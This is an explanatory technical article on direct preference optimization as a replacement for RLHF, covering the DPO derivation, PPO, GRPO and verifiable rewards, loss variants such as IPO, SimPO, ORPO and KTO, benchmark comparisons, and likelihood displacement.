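# Direct preference optimization as a replacement for reinforcement learning, and whether comparisons of whole answers can teach reasoning step by step

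## Learning from preferences, and learning to reason

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a judge has marked one answer in each pair as better. A classification loss shifts the model toward the better answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed the method as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older technique behind ChatGPT. RLHF uses the same comparisons in two stages. Developers first train a second model to score answers, then repeatedly sample new answers from the language model and reinforce the ones with high scores. DPO needs no separate scoring model, and the language model writes no new answers during training.

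Early work on both direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning from preferences used tasks like summarizing and chatting, where the quality of an answer is a matter of taste. Since then developers have turned to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of words of them, before answering. A comparison of two such texts records only which one is better, which is a single bit of information. It is much less clear whether one bit per pair is enough to teach a model to reason than whether it can teach a model to be polite.

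### The probability of an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Learning" can be one token, or "learn" and "-ing" can be two. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (Meta's Llama 3 has about 128,000). To produce an answer, the software draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ with $m$ tokens is therefore a product, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write as

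$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Such products shrink fast. If each of 200 tokens has probability 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 in ten billion. Training code works with the logarithm instead, which turns the product into a sum with one term per token. Any change in the log probability of an answer is therefore the sum of changes at single tokens, and hence at single steps of reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model in training, seen as a distribution over answers.

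A model that has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict the next token in a huge body of text, is not yet much use as an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large Llama base model given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced the right name, then continued with text about executive orders, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar for 2009.

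Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first step in correcting a pretrained model's behavior. People, or a stronger model, write good answers to a set of prompts, and training minimizes $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ on these demonstrations, which raises the probability of each demonstrated token given the ones before it. The demonstrations for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, covered about 13,000 prompts. Later training starts from the resulting model, and a frozen copy of it is usually the reference model, which is used to measure how far the policy has moved.

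### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Demonstrations are expensive, and for tone, tact or safety there is often no single correct text to imitate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In one of their examples, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political officeholders change. The user prefers the second answer. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer form a preference pair.

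*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI collected comparisons for InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, across 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields every pair it contains, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so many of the labels would have been different if another contractor had done the ranking.

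A language model can replace the human judge. In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, a model picks the better of two answers using written principles. This is far cheaper than human judging, but any bias in the judging model carries over into the labels. Problems with a known solution do not need a model as judge either. In the DPO experiments of *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a rule sorted sampled solutions into better and worse by checking their final answers.

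To get from "better" and "worse" to numbers, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x, y)$, its reward, and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With a gap of 0 the choice is a coin flip. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. (That the first of these figures matches the contractors' agreement rate is a coincidence. Two people also agree when both pick the worse answer, so if every pair had the same gap and people chose independently, 73% agreement would take a gap of about 1.6.)

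Comparisons cannot determine the rewards themselves, because the formula uses only the gap between two rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves all the predicted choices the same. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

### The two stages of RLHF

In the first stage of RLHF, developers train a reward model. They typically take the fine-tuned language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and fit it to the pairs by minimizing

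$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. This is ordinary classification: the loss is small when the reward model puts the chosen answer well above the rejected one.

The second stage changes the policy so that it earns a high reward without drifting far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

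The first term is the expected reward of answers sampled from the policy. The second is the KL penalty, which is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. The divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over those same answers. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty subtracts about 0.23 from the reward of an answer that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model.

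The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model because the reward model is only an estimate, accurate for answers like those the labelers saw. Without the penalty, a policy trained to maximize the estimated reward ends up writing text unlike those answers, which the reward model scores too highly. Liu and colleagues describe typical results, such as bloated, repetitive or overdone prose that scores well but that human readers dislike. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since the policy could otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

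The objective is awkward to optimize because its expectation is over text that the policy generates by sampling discrete tokens, and gradients can't pass back through the sampling. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by having the policy generate answers, scoring them, and then updating the policy. The update makes the tokens of answers that score better than expected more probable, and those of answers that score worse less probable. The algorithms differ mainly in how they set the expected score and what does the scoring.

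**PPO** (proximal policy optimization) was the standard choice in early RLHF. The policy samples an answer to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores the finished text. A value model estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. Each token's advantage is the difference between the reward that followed and the value model's estimate. The update uses these advantages to raise or lower token probabilities, and clipping removes the incentive to push a probability further once it has left a narrow band around its old value. PPO trains the value model alongside the policy, so it keeps four models in memory: the policy, reference model, reward model and value model. The value model is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* notes that it is also hard to train, because the reward usually arrives only at the last token while the value model has to be accurate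 at every token.

**GRPO** (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in the same work, drops the value model. The policy samples a group of answers to each question (64 in DeepSeek's run), the reward model scores each one, and the group's average reward replaces the value model's prediction. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the other six are wrong and get 0. Every token of a right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and every token of a wrong one gets about −0.58. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. The policy, reference model and reward model remain in memory.

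**RLVR** (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) changes how answers are scored and can run with either PPO or GRPO. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe that kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function. In *Lecture 5* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert gives the example of a policy asked for the sum of all primes below 20. The policy samples a worked answer, a program extracts the final number, and the reward is 1 if that number is 77. The policy is then updated as before. PPO, which the Tulu 3 team used, keeps three models in memory (policy, reference model and value model). GRPO needs two, and often only one, because training on single-turn math problems usually sets the penalty weight $\beta$ to zero, which removes the need for a reference model. The penalty seemed unnecessary there because an arithmetic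 checker is much harder to fool than a learned model of human preferences, though Lambert observes that it is coming back for long tasks in which a model uses tools. RLVR only works when a program can check the answers, so Liu and colleagues treat it as a complement to RLHF, which is still needed for qualities such as tone and helpfulness.

### A chain that goes wrong at step three

Take this problem. A school buys 6 boxes of 24 pencils, and 18 of the pencils arrive broken. The school divides the rest equally among 7 classes, each of which already has 5 pencils. How many pencils does each class have now? A model might write:

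1. 6 × 24 = 144 pencils in all.
2. 144 − 18 = 126 pencils that work.
3. 126 ÷ 7 = 16 new pencils for each class.
4. 16 + 5 = 21 pencils in each class.

The division in step three should give 18, and the answer should be 23.

An outcome reward scores the final result. Here it is 0, the same score a page of gibberish would get. GRPO then gives all four steps, including the two correct ones, the same advantage. An outcome reward can also reward faulty reasoning. If the model had also misread the 5 as a 7 in the last step, the two mistakes would have cancelled out, and the chain would have received the full reward for reaching 23.

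A process reward is a score for each step. Steps one and two get 1, and step three gets 0. The score for step four depends on convention, because the addition is correct but uses a wrong number. A model trained to give these scores is called a process reward model (PRM), and training one requires a source of judgments on individual steps.

DeepSeek tried GRPO with both kinds of reward. For the second kind, its recipe normalizes the step scores across the group, then gives each token the sum of the scores from its own step onward. If half of all the steps in the group are right, a right step scores +1 and a wrong one −1. If step four counts as wrong, the four steps receive totals of 0, −1, −2 and −1. The faulty division in step three gets the heaviest penalty, as it should, but step two is also penalized, even though it was correct, because of the errors after it. Step scores therefore make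 the signal much more precise, but the total for each step still depends partly on later steps.

Most RLVR methods use outcome rewards alone. *Guided by Trajectories* (2026), a paper on models that call tools while they reason, criticizes these rewards for being very sparse and doing little to constrain the intermediate steps. It also cites DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained on the correctness of its final answers, as evidence that such rewards can substantially improve reasoning. So training on outcomes can work, at least when the policy keeps sampling new answers and a program checks them.

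DPO trains without fresh samples but still relies on judgments of whole answers. Its loss can be computed from a fixed set of pairs and the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the answers in them. If one answer in a pair is the chain above and the other is a chain that reaches 23, the label marks the second as better but does not single out the division. The open questions are whether a supervised loss of this kind can replace the reinforcement learning loop at all, and whether judgments of whole answers can teach a model which steps to take.

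## How DPO replaces the reinforcement learning loop with a classification loss

RLHF needs reinforcement learning in its second stage because the policy has to generate the answers that the reward model scores. DPO avoids that stage by using the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective, which pairs every reward function with one best policy. Rafailov and colleagues used this pairing to fit the policy directly and derive the reward from it, rather than fitting a reward first and then searching for its best policy.

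### From a reward to its best policy, and back

For a single prompt $x$, let $\ell_\pi(y) = \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ be the log-ratio of an answer under the policy $\pi$. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio, so the RLHF objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \ell_\pi(y) \,\big].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimization, and the reward can move inside the logarithm as $e^{r/\beta}$. With $q(y)$ for the product of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ and $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, the problem becomes

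$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(y)} \right].$$

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the denominator. The trouble is that the denominator isn't a probability distribution, because its values over all answers don't sum to 1. Dividing it by their sum, the partition function $Z(x)$, fixes that:

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

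The quantity to minimize is now $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on the policy, so only the divergence matters. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference probability of each answer multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

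Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, and $\beta = 1$.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × $e^{r}$ | Optimal probability | Log-ratio, optimal to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.36 | −0.33 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 2.217 | 0.59 | +0.67 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.05 | −1.33 |

The fourth column sums to $Z = 3.776$. The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.53 and a KL penalty of 0.21, for a net reward of about 1.33. Staying at the reference model would give a net reward of 1.10. Always giving answer B would give the full reward of 2, but the penalty of 1.20 would reduce the net reward to 0.80. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy gives B more than 99.9% of the time. At $\beta = 10$ it stays close to the reference model, with probabilities of 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18.

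Researchers knew this formula before DPO, but they couldn't use it to compute a policy for a real language model, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{1021}$ possible answers of 200 tokens.

The second step is to solve the same formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, \ell_{\pi^*}(y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

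The first term is the implicit reward. It is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's. In the table $\beta = 1$, so the implicit rewards are the log-ratios in the last column. Each is lower than the true reward by $\log Z$, which is 1.33. Because this offset is the same for all three answers, the gaps between their implicit rewards equal the gaps between their true rewards. B's reward is 1 higher than A's and 2 higher than C's in both cases, and these gaps can be calculated without knowing $Z$.

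The Bradley–Terry model only uses gaps, so in the third step $Z(x)$ cancels. Substituting the expression for the reward into the formula for the chance of a preference leaves

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big( \beta\, \ell_{\pi^*}(y_1) - \beta\, \ell_{\pi^*}(y_2) \big).$$

A computer can evaluate the right-hand side easily. It takes four log probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model.

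So far this is a fact about the optimal policy, which nobody has yet. The last step turns the fact into a training method. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ where $\pi^*$ stood, and choose its parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The negative log-likelihood of a pair with chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$ is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \beta\, \ell_\theta(y_w) - \beta\, \ell_\theta(y_l) \big), \qquad \ell_\theta(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

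The DPO loss is the same one that trains the reward model in the first stage of RLHF, except that it uses implicit rewards instead of a separate network's scores. It contains no expectation over the policy's own samples, so it avoids the obstacle that led RLHF to use reinforcement learning.

### What one update does

Write $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ for the implicit reward of the policy in training. The gradient of the loss on one pair is

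$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\, \ell_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta\, \ell_\theta(y_l)\Big].$$

The reference model is frozen, so a log-ratio changes only when the policy's own log probability does. Training moves against the gradient, so the bracketed term raises the log probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of the bracket scales this update, and it equals the probability of the wrong preference under the current implicit reward.

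Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The policy makes the chosen answer about 7.4 times as probable as the reference model does, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5, the loss is 0.474 and the weight is 0.378. At the start of training the policy and the reference model are the same, so every pair has a margin of 0, a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the weight would be 0.622. Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly therefore change it more than pairs it ranks correctly.

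The weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the log probability of chosen answers and lowering that of rejected ones without the weight, and the model could degenerate. This makes sense because a log probability has no lower limit, so without the weight, the policy can keep lowering the rejected answer's probability long after the pair is in the right order.

$\beta$ also keeps the policy near the reference model through this weight. With $\beta = 0.5$, the log-ratios above would give a margin of 2.5 and a weight of 0.076. That is 15% of the starting weight, compared with 76% at $\beta = 0.1$, so a larger $\beta$ makes the update shrink after a smaller change in the policy.

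Disagreement between judges also limits how far the margin grows. If many people compare the same two answers and 73% prefer the first, most labels push the margin up, but 27% push it down, and the downward pushes get stronger as the margin grows. The upward and downward pushes balance at a margin of 1, the reward gap that Bradley–Terry assigns to a 73% preference. At $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratios then differ by 10.

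### Which rewards a policy can stand for

Writing the reward as a log-ratio loses nothing of importance, by Theorem 1 of Rafailov and colleagues. They call two reward functions equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt, so that $r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$. Comparisons can't distinguish equivalent rewards, but choosing a policy doesn't require distinguishing them, because they share the same optimal policy. For example, adding 10 to all three rewards in the table multiplies $Z$ and every entry in the fourth column by $e^{10}$, so the optimal probabilities don't change.

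The theorem states that every such class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form $\beta \log \big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ for some policy $\pi$. To prove this, we subtract $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward $r$ in the class. The result stays in the class because the subtracted term depends only on the prompt. By the inversion formula, the new reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of $r$'s optimal policy to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the example, the subtraction turns the rewards (1, 2, 0) into (−0.33, 0.67, −1.33). A further proposition shows that each class contains exactly one reward of this form, the one for which $\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} = 1$.

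The proof assumes that $\beta$ is positive, that the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero, and that $\pi$ can be any distribution. So the theorem guarantees that a suitable policy exists, but not that a finite set of pairs will determine it or that training will find it. The equivalence with RLHF can fail for either reason.

The derivation also works for rankings of more than two answers. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to these rankings, and $Z(x)$ cancels there too. A ranking of nine answers, like those OpenAI's contractors produced for InstructGPT, could enter the loss whole instead of as 36 pairs. Lambert notes in his book chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that people use this version far less.

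### What leaves the pipeline and what stays

A DPO training step runs both answers of a pair through the policy, adds up the log probabilities of each answer's tokens, subtracts the reference model's total for the same answer, and applies the loss to the difference between the two results. The policy and the reference model together replace the reward model, and training skips the slow step of generating text token by token.

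DPO doesn't need PPO's value model either. Rafailov and colleagues show that $\beta \log Z(x)$ plays a closely related role in the RLHF objective, acting as a kind of value for the prompt under the reference model. Leaving it out of that objective wouldn't change the best policy, but it could make the gradient estimates so noisy that learning becomes unstable. DPO compares two answers to the same prompt, so any term that depends only on the prompt cancels and doesn't have to be estimated.

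DPO still needs the reference model, but doesn't have to keep it in memory. The model is frozen, so developers can compute its log probabilities for the whole dataset once, store them, and unload it. Lambert estimates that this saves about half of peak memory.

The preference data stays as well, and its quality matters more because the policy now trains on nothing else. The derivation is cleanest when the reference model wrote both answers in each pair. When the answers come from an unknown model, as in the dialogue data that Rafailov and colleagues used, they first fine-tune a model on the chosen answers and use that as the reference. Later recipes have moved away from answers written by the model being trained. Lambert reports that for two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen answers and one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones, on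 the theory that the contrast within a pair matters more than which model wrote the answers.

The last thing to survive is $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. In a reinforcement learning run, developers can measure the divergence as training proceeds and adjust the penalty. DPO offers less control, as Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, points out: the dataset and the chosen $\beta$ together fix the solution that training heads for. The other setting that needs care is the learning rate. According to Lambert, DPO caught on only after a delay of some months, once people had discovered that it works best with surprisingly low ones. (The original experiments used one millionth.)

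### Variants that change the loss

Lambert describes SLiC-HF, which came shortly before DPO, as the first method of this kind. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives its loss alongside DPO's. SLiC-HF penalizes a pair until the log probability of the chosen answer exceeds that of the rejected one by a fixed margin, and adds an ordinary fine-tuning term on a good answer. It has no reference model and was not derived from the RLHF objective. Later variants of DPO also use a fixed margin, drop the reference model, or add a fine-tuning term.

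**IPO**, or identity preference optimization, replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that has a target margin, to fix a weakness in the balance described above. If 27% of judges disagree, the margin settles at 1. If nobody disagrees, which is always the case when each pair has a single label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) trace this to what the objective rewards. Under Bradley–Terry, an answer that always wins has an infinitely higher reward, which no KL penalty can offset. They instead reward the policy for its win rate, the chance that its answer beats one from a fixed comparison policy. A win rate can't exceed 1, so the penalty always has an effect.

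Let $h$ be the log-ratio of the chosen answer minus the log-ratio of the rejected one. The DPO loss is then $-\log \sigma(\beta h)$, and the IPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left( h - \frac{1}{2\beta} \right)^2.$$

The target comes from counting each labelled pair in both orders. In the preferred order, the pair counts as 1, which corresponds to a difference of $1/\beta$. In reverse order, it counts as 0, which corresponds to a difference of 0. The sum of the two squared errors is smallest halfway between these values, at $1/(2\beta)$. For $\beta = 0.1$ that is 5, which is also the difference in the worked example, with its log-ratios of +2 and −3. IPO would leave that difference unchanged, while DPO would keep increasing it at three quarters of the initial strength. If the difference grew to 9, IPO would reduce it. The evidence in the original paper is mostly theoretical, with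 experiments on small artificial choice problems rather than language models.

**SimPO** drops the reference model and scores an answer by its average log probability per token. DPO and IPO instead measure how far an answer's probability has moved from the reference model's, so their loss can be low even when the policy still gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that at zero IPO loss, the policy's log-ratio between the chosen and rejected answers equals the reference model's log-ratio plus the constant target. If the reference model gave the rejected answer 3,000 times the probability of the chosen one (a difference of 8 on the log scale), a perfect fit with a target of 5 still leaves it 20 times as probable. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) report in *SimPO* that after DPO training, the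 chosen answer had the higher average log probability in only about half of the training pairs.

Their loss uses the average directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma \right),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\gamma$ is a target margin. Dividing by length matters because log probabilities add up. If every token has probability 0.9, an answer of 100 tokens has a log probability of −10.5 and one of 200 tokens has −21.1, although neither is less fluent than the other. Without the division, a model trained on pairs with a longer chosen answer has to inflate the probability of long text to get the order right, and Meng and colleagues did see longer and worse answers when they removed it. The margin $\gamma$ shifts the loss without capping it. Good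 settings were 2.0 to 2.5 for $\beta$ and 0.5 to 1.5 for $\gamma$. At $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, a chosen answer with a typical token probability of 0.9 meets the margin once the rejected answer's falls below about 0.55.

SimPO has no KL penalty, explicit or implicit, and $\beta$ is now only a scale factor. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data to keep the policy from forgetting what it had learned. They report that the policy stayed close to its starting point in their runs even without the penalty, but the loss does not guarantee this.

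**ORPO** folds the comparison into supervised fine-tuning, so that one stage does the work of two. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, began with a side effect of fine-tuning. They trained a small model on only the chosen answers from a dialogue dataset, and the log probability of the rejected answers rose as well. Fine-tuning had taught the model the general manner of a dialogue, which good and bad answers share. Their remedy adds a term for the rejected answer:

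$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left( \log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_l \mid x)} \right), \qquad \text{odds}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 - P(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $P$ is the typical token probability of an answer (the geometric mean over its tokens), and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the usual fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer. If the two answers have typical token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, their odds are 9 and 2.33, and the comparison term is 0.23 before weighting. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the value used for one of the paper's larger models, it adds 0.023 to a fine-tuning loss of 0.105 per token. Most of the loss at that point comes from imitating the chosen answer, with a light penalty on the rejected one. Training needs neither a reference model nor an earlier fine-tuning stage.

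**KTO** does away with pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed it in *KTO* (2024) for data in which each answer carries only a label of desirable or undesirable, like a thumbs-up in a chat window. A program that checks final answers produces such labels too: it can mark the pencil solution that ended in 21 as undesirable without finding a correct solution to set beside it. The name stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), which builds on the method, gives the loss for a desirable answer as

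$$\lambda_D\Big[1 - \sigma\Big(\beta\Big(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - z_0\Big)\Big)\Big].$$

For an undesirable answer, the difference inside $\sigma$ changes sign and a second weight, $\lambda_U$, replaces $\lambda_D$. The baseline $z_0$, which is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, takes the place of the missing second answer. A desirable answer's log-probability has to rise by more than the policy's average drift from the reference model. The two weights let developers count bad answers more heavily than good ones, or make up for having few of one kind.

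KTO also differs from DPO on hard cases. DPO's weight approaches 1 for a pair that the policy orders very badly. With $z_0$ held fixed, KTO's gradient fades both for answers that the policy already handles well and for those it gets badly wrong. This should limit the damage from a mistaken label, but it should also reduce what the policy learns from correct labels on hard answers.

Meng and colleagues compared all of these in 2024 on two versions of Mistral, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One had only had supervised fine-tuning on open data, and the other was Mistral AI's finished instruction-following model. The first two columns of results come from AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers to 805 questions with its own, and the score is corrected for length. The last column comes from Arena-Hard, which compares each model's answers to 500 technical questions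 with those of an older GPT-4.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, fine-tuned start (%) | AlpacaEval 2, instruct start (%) | Arena-Hard, instruct start (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 8.4 | 17.1 | 12.6 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 16.2 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 | 17.9 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 20.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 21.0 |

SimPO scores highest in every column, but its inventors ran the tests. The order of the other losses depends on the benchmark, with ORPO behind DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and well ahead of it on Arena-Hard. Hong and colleagues, testing their own method, had reported a far bigger win for ORPO on AlpacaEval 2. On Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, ORPO scored 6.35% against 0.78% for fine-tuning followed by DPO. Their DPO baseline looks weak, however, because the same recipe on a Llama 2 model produced text that they couldn't evaluate.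 Judging by these tests, the gap between two losses depends a good deal on the starting model, the benchmark and how much care went into the baseline. Lambert, who has trained several open models with DPO, concludes that the choice among these losses matters far less than the initial model and the data.

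## Where the equivalence with reinforcement learning breaks

Real training doesn't meet the conditions that guarantee DPO will match RLHF. A dataset usually has only two answers per prompt, which is too few to determine the reward. A language model also uses the same limited set of parameters for every prompt, so it can't represent every distribution. RLHF has the same limits, but they distort its result differently, so the two methods can produce different policies from the same starting model and preference pairs.

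### When both answers become less likely

The DPO loss on a pair depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. In the earlier worked example, these were +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. Log-ratios of −5 and −10 also differ by 5, so they give the same loss, even though the chosen answer then has only about 1/150 of its probability under the reference model, and the rejected answer about 1/22,000.

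Probabilities sum to 1, so the lost probability has to go to other answers, and the pair doesn't specify which ones. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log probability of the chosen answers while the loss also falls. The paper calls it benign if the probability moves to answers about as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

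Earlier work had blamed the effect on limited model capacity, on interference between many training examples or tokens, or on the fine-tuning stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues reproduced it in a minimal experiment, in which a model read a statement and replied with a single token for whether it agreed. They briefly fine-tuned the model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of replies. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but it went to variants like lower-case "yes", which is harmless. They got similar results without the fine-tuning stage, and with IPO in place of DPO.

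The cause is how a language model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a hidden vector $h$, and the score of each token $z$ is the inner product of $h$ with an output vector $W_z$. To raise the score of "No" relative to "Never", training moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$. Any other token then gains to the extent that its output vector points the same way. "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, and the subtraction can cancel most of it or even reverse it.

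In a toy example, the output vectors have two coordinates, one for agreement and one for emphasis. The vector for "Yes" is (1, 0), for "No" (−1, 0) and for "Never" (−2, 1). Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (1, −1). If $h$ moves by twice that amount, the score of "Yes" rises by 2, while "No" falls by 2 and "Never" by 6.

| Token | Probability before | Probability after | Log-ratio |
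|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.10 | 0.865 | +2.2 |
| No (chosen) | 0.85 | 0.135 | −1.8 |
| Never (rejected) | 0.05 | 0.0001 | −5.8 |

The gap between the two log-ratios has grown from 0 to 4, so the DPO loss has gone down, and the model now answers "Yes" 87% of the time. (In real training the output vectors move too, which offsets part of the fall.)

For answers of many tokens, similarity between the hidden vectors matters as well. Let $H(y)$ be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of answer $y$. Razin and colleagues give each pair a score called CHES, for centered hidden embedding similarity:

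$$\text{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H(y_w), H(y_l) \rangle - \lVert H(y_w) \rVert^2.$$

Their analysis links higher scores to more displacement. It assumes that training can set each hidden vector freely, which isn't true of a real network, so they tested the prediction. They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by this score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each set separately. The log probability of the chosen answers rose in the sets with low scores and fell further as the scores got higher in the others. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one answer into the other, had almost no predictive value, although earlier work had suggested it as the explanation.

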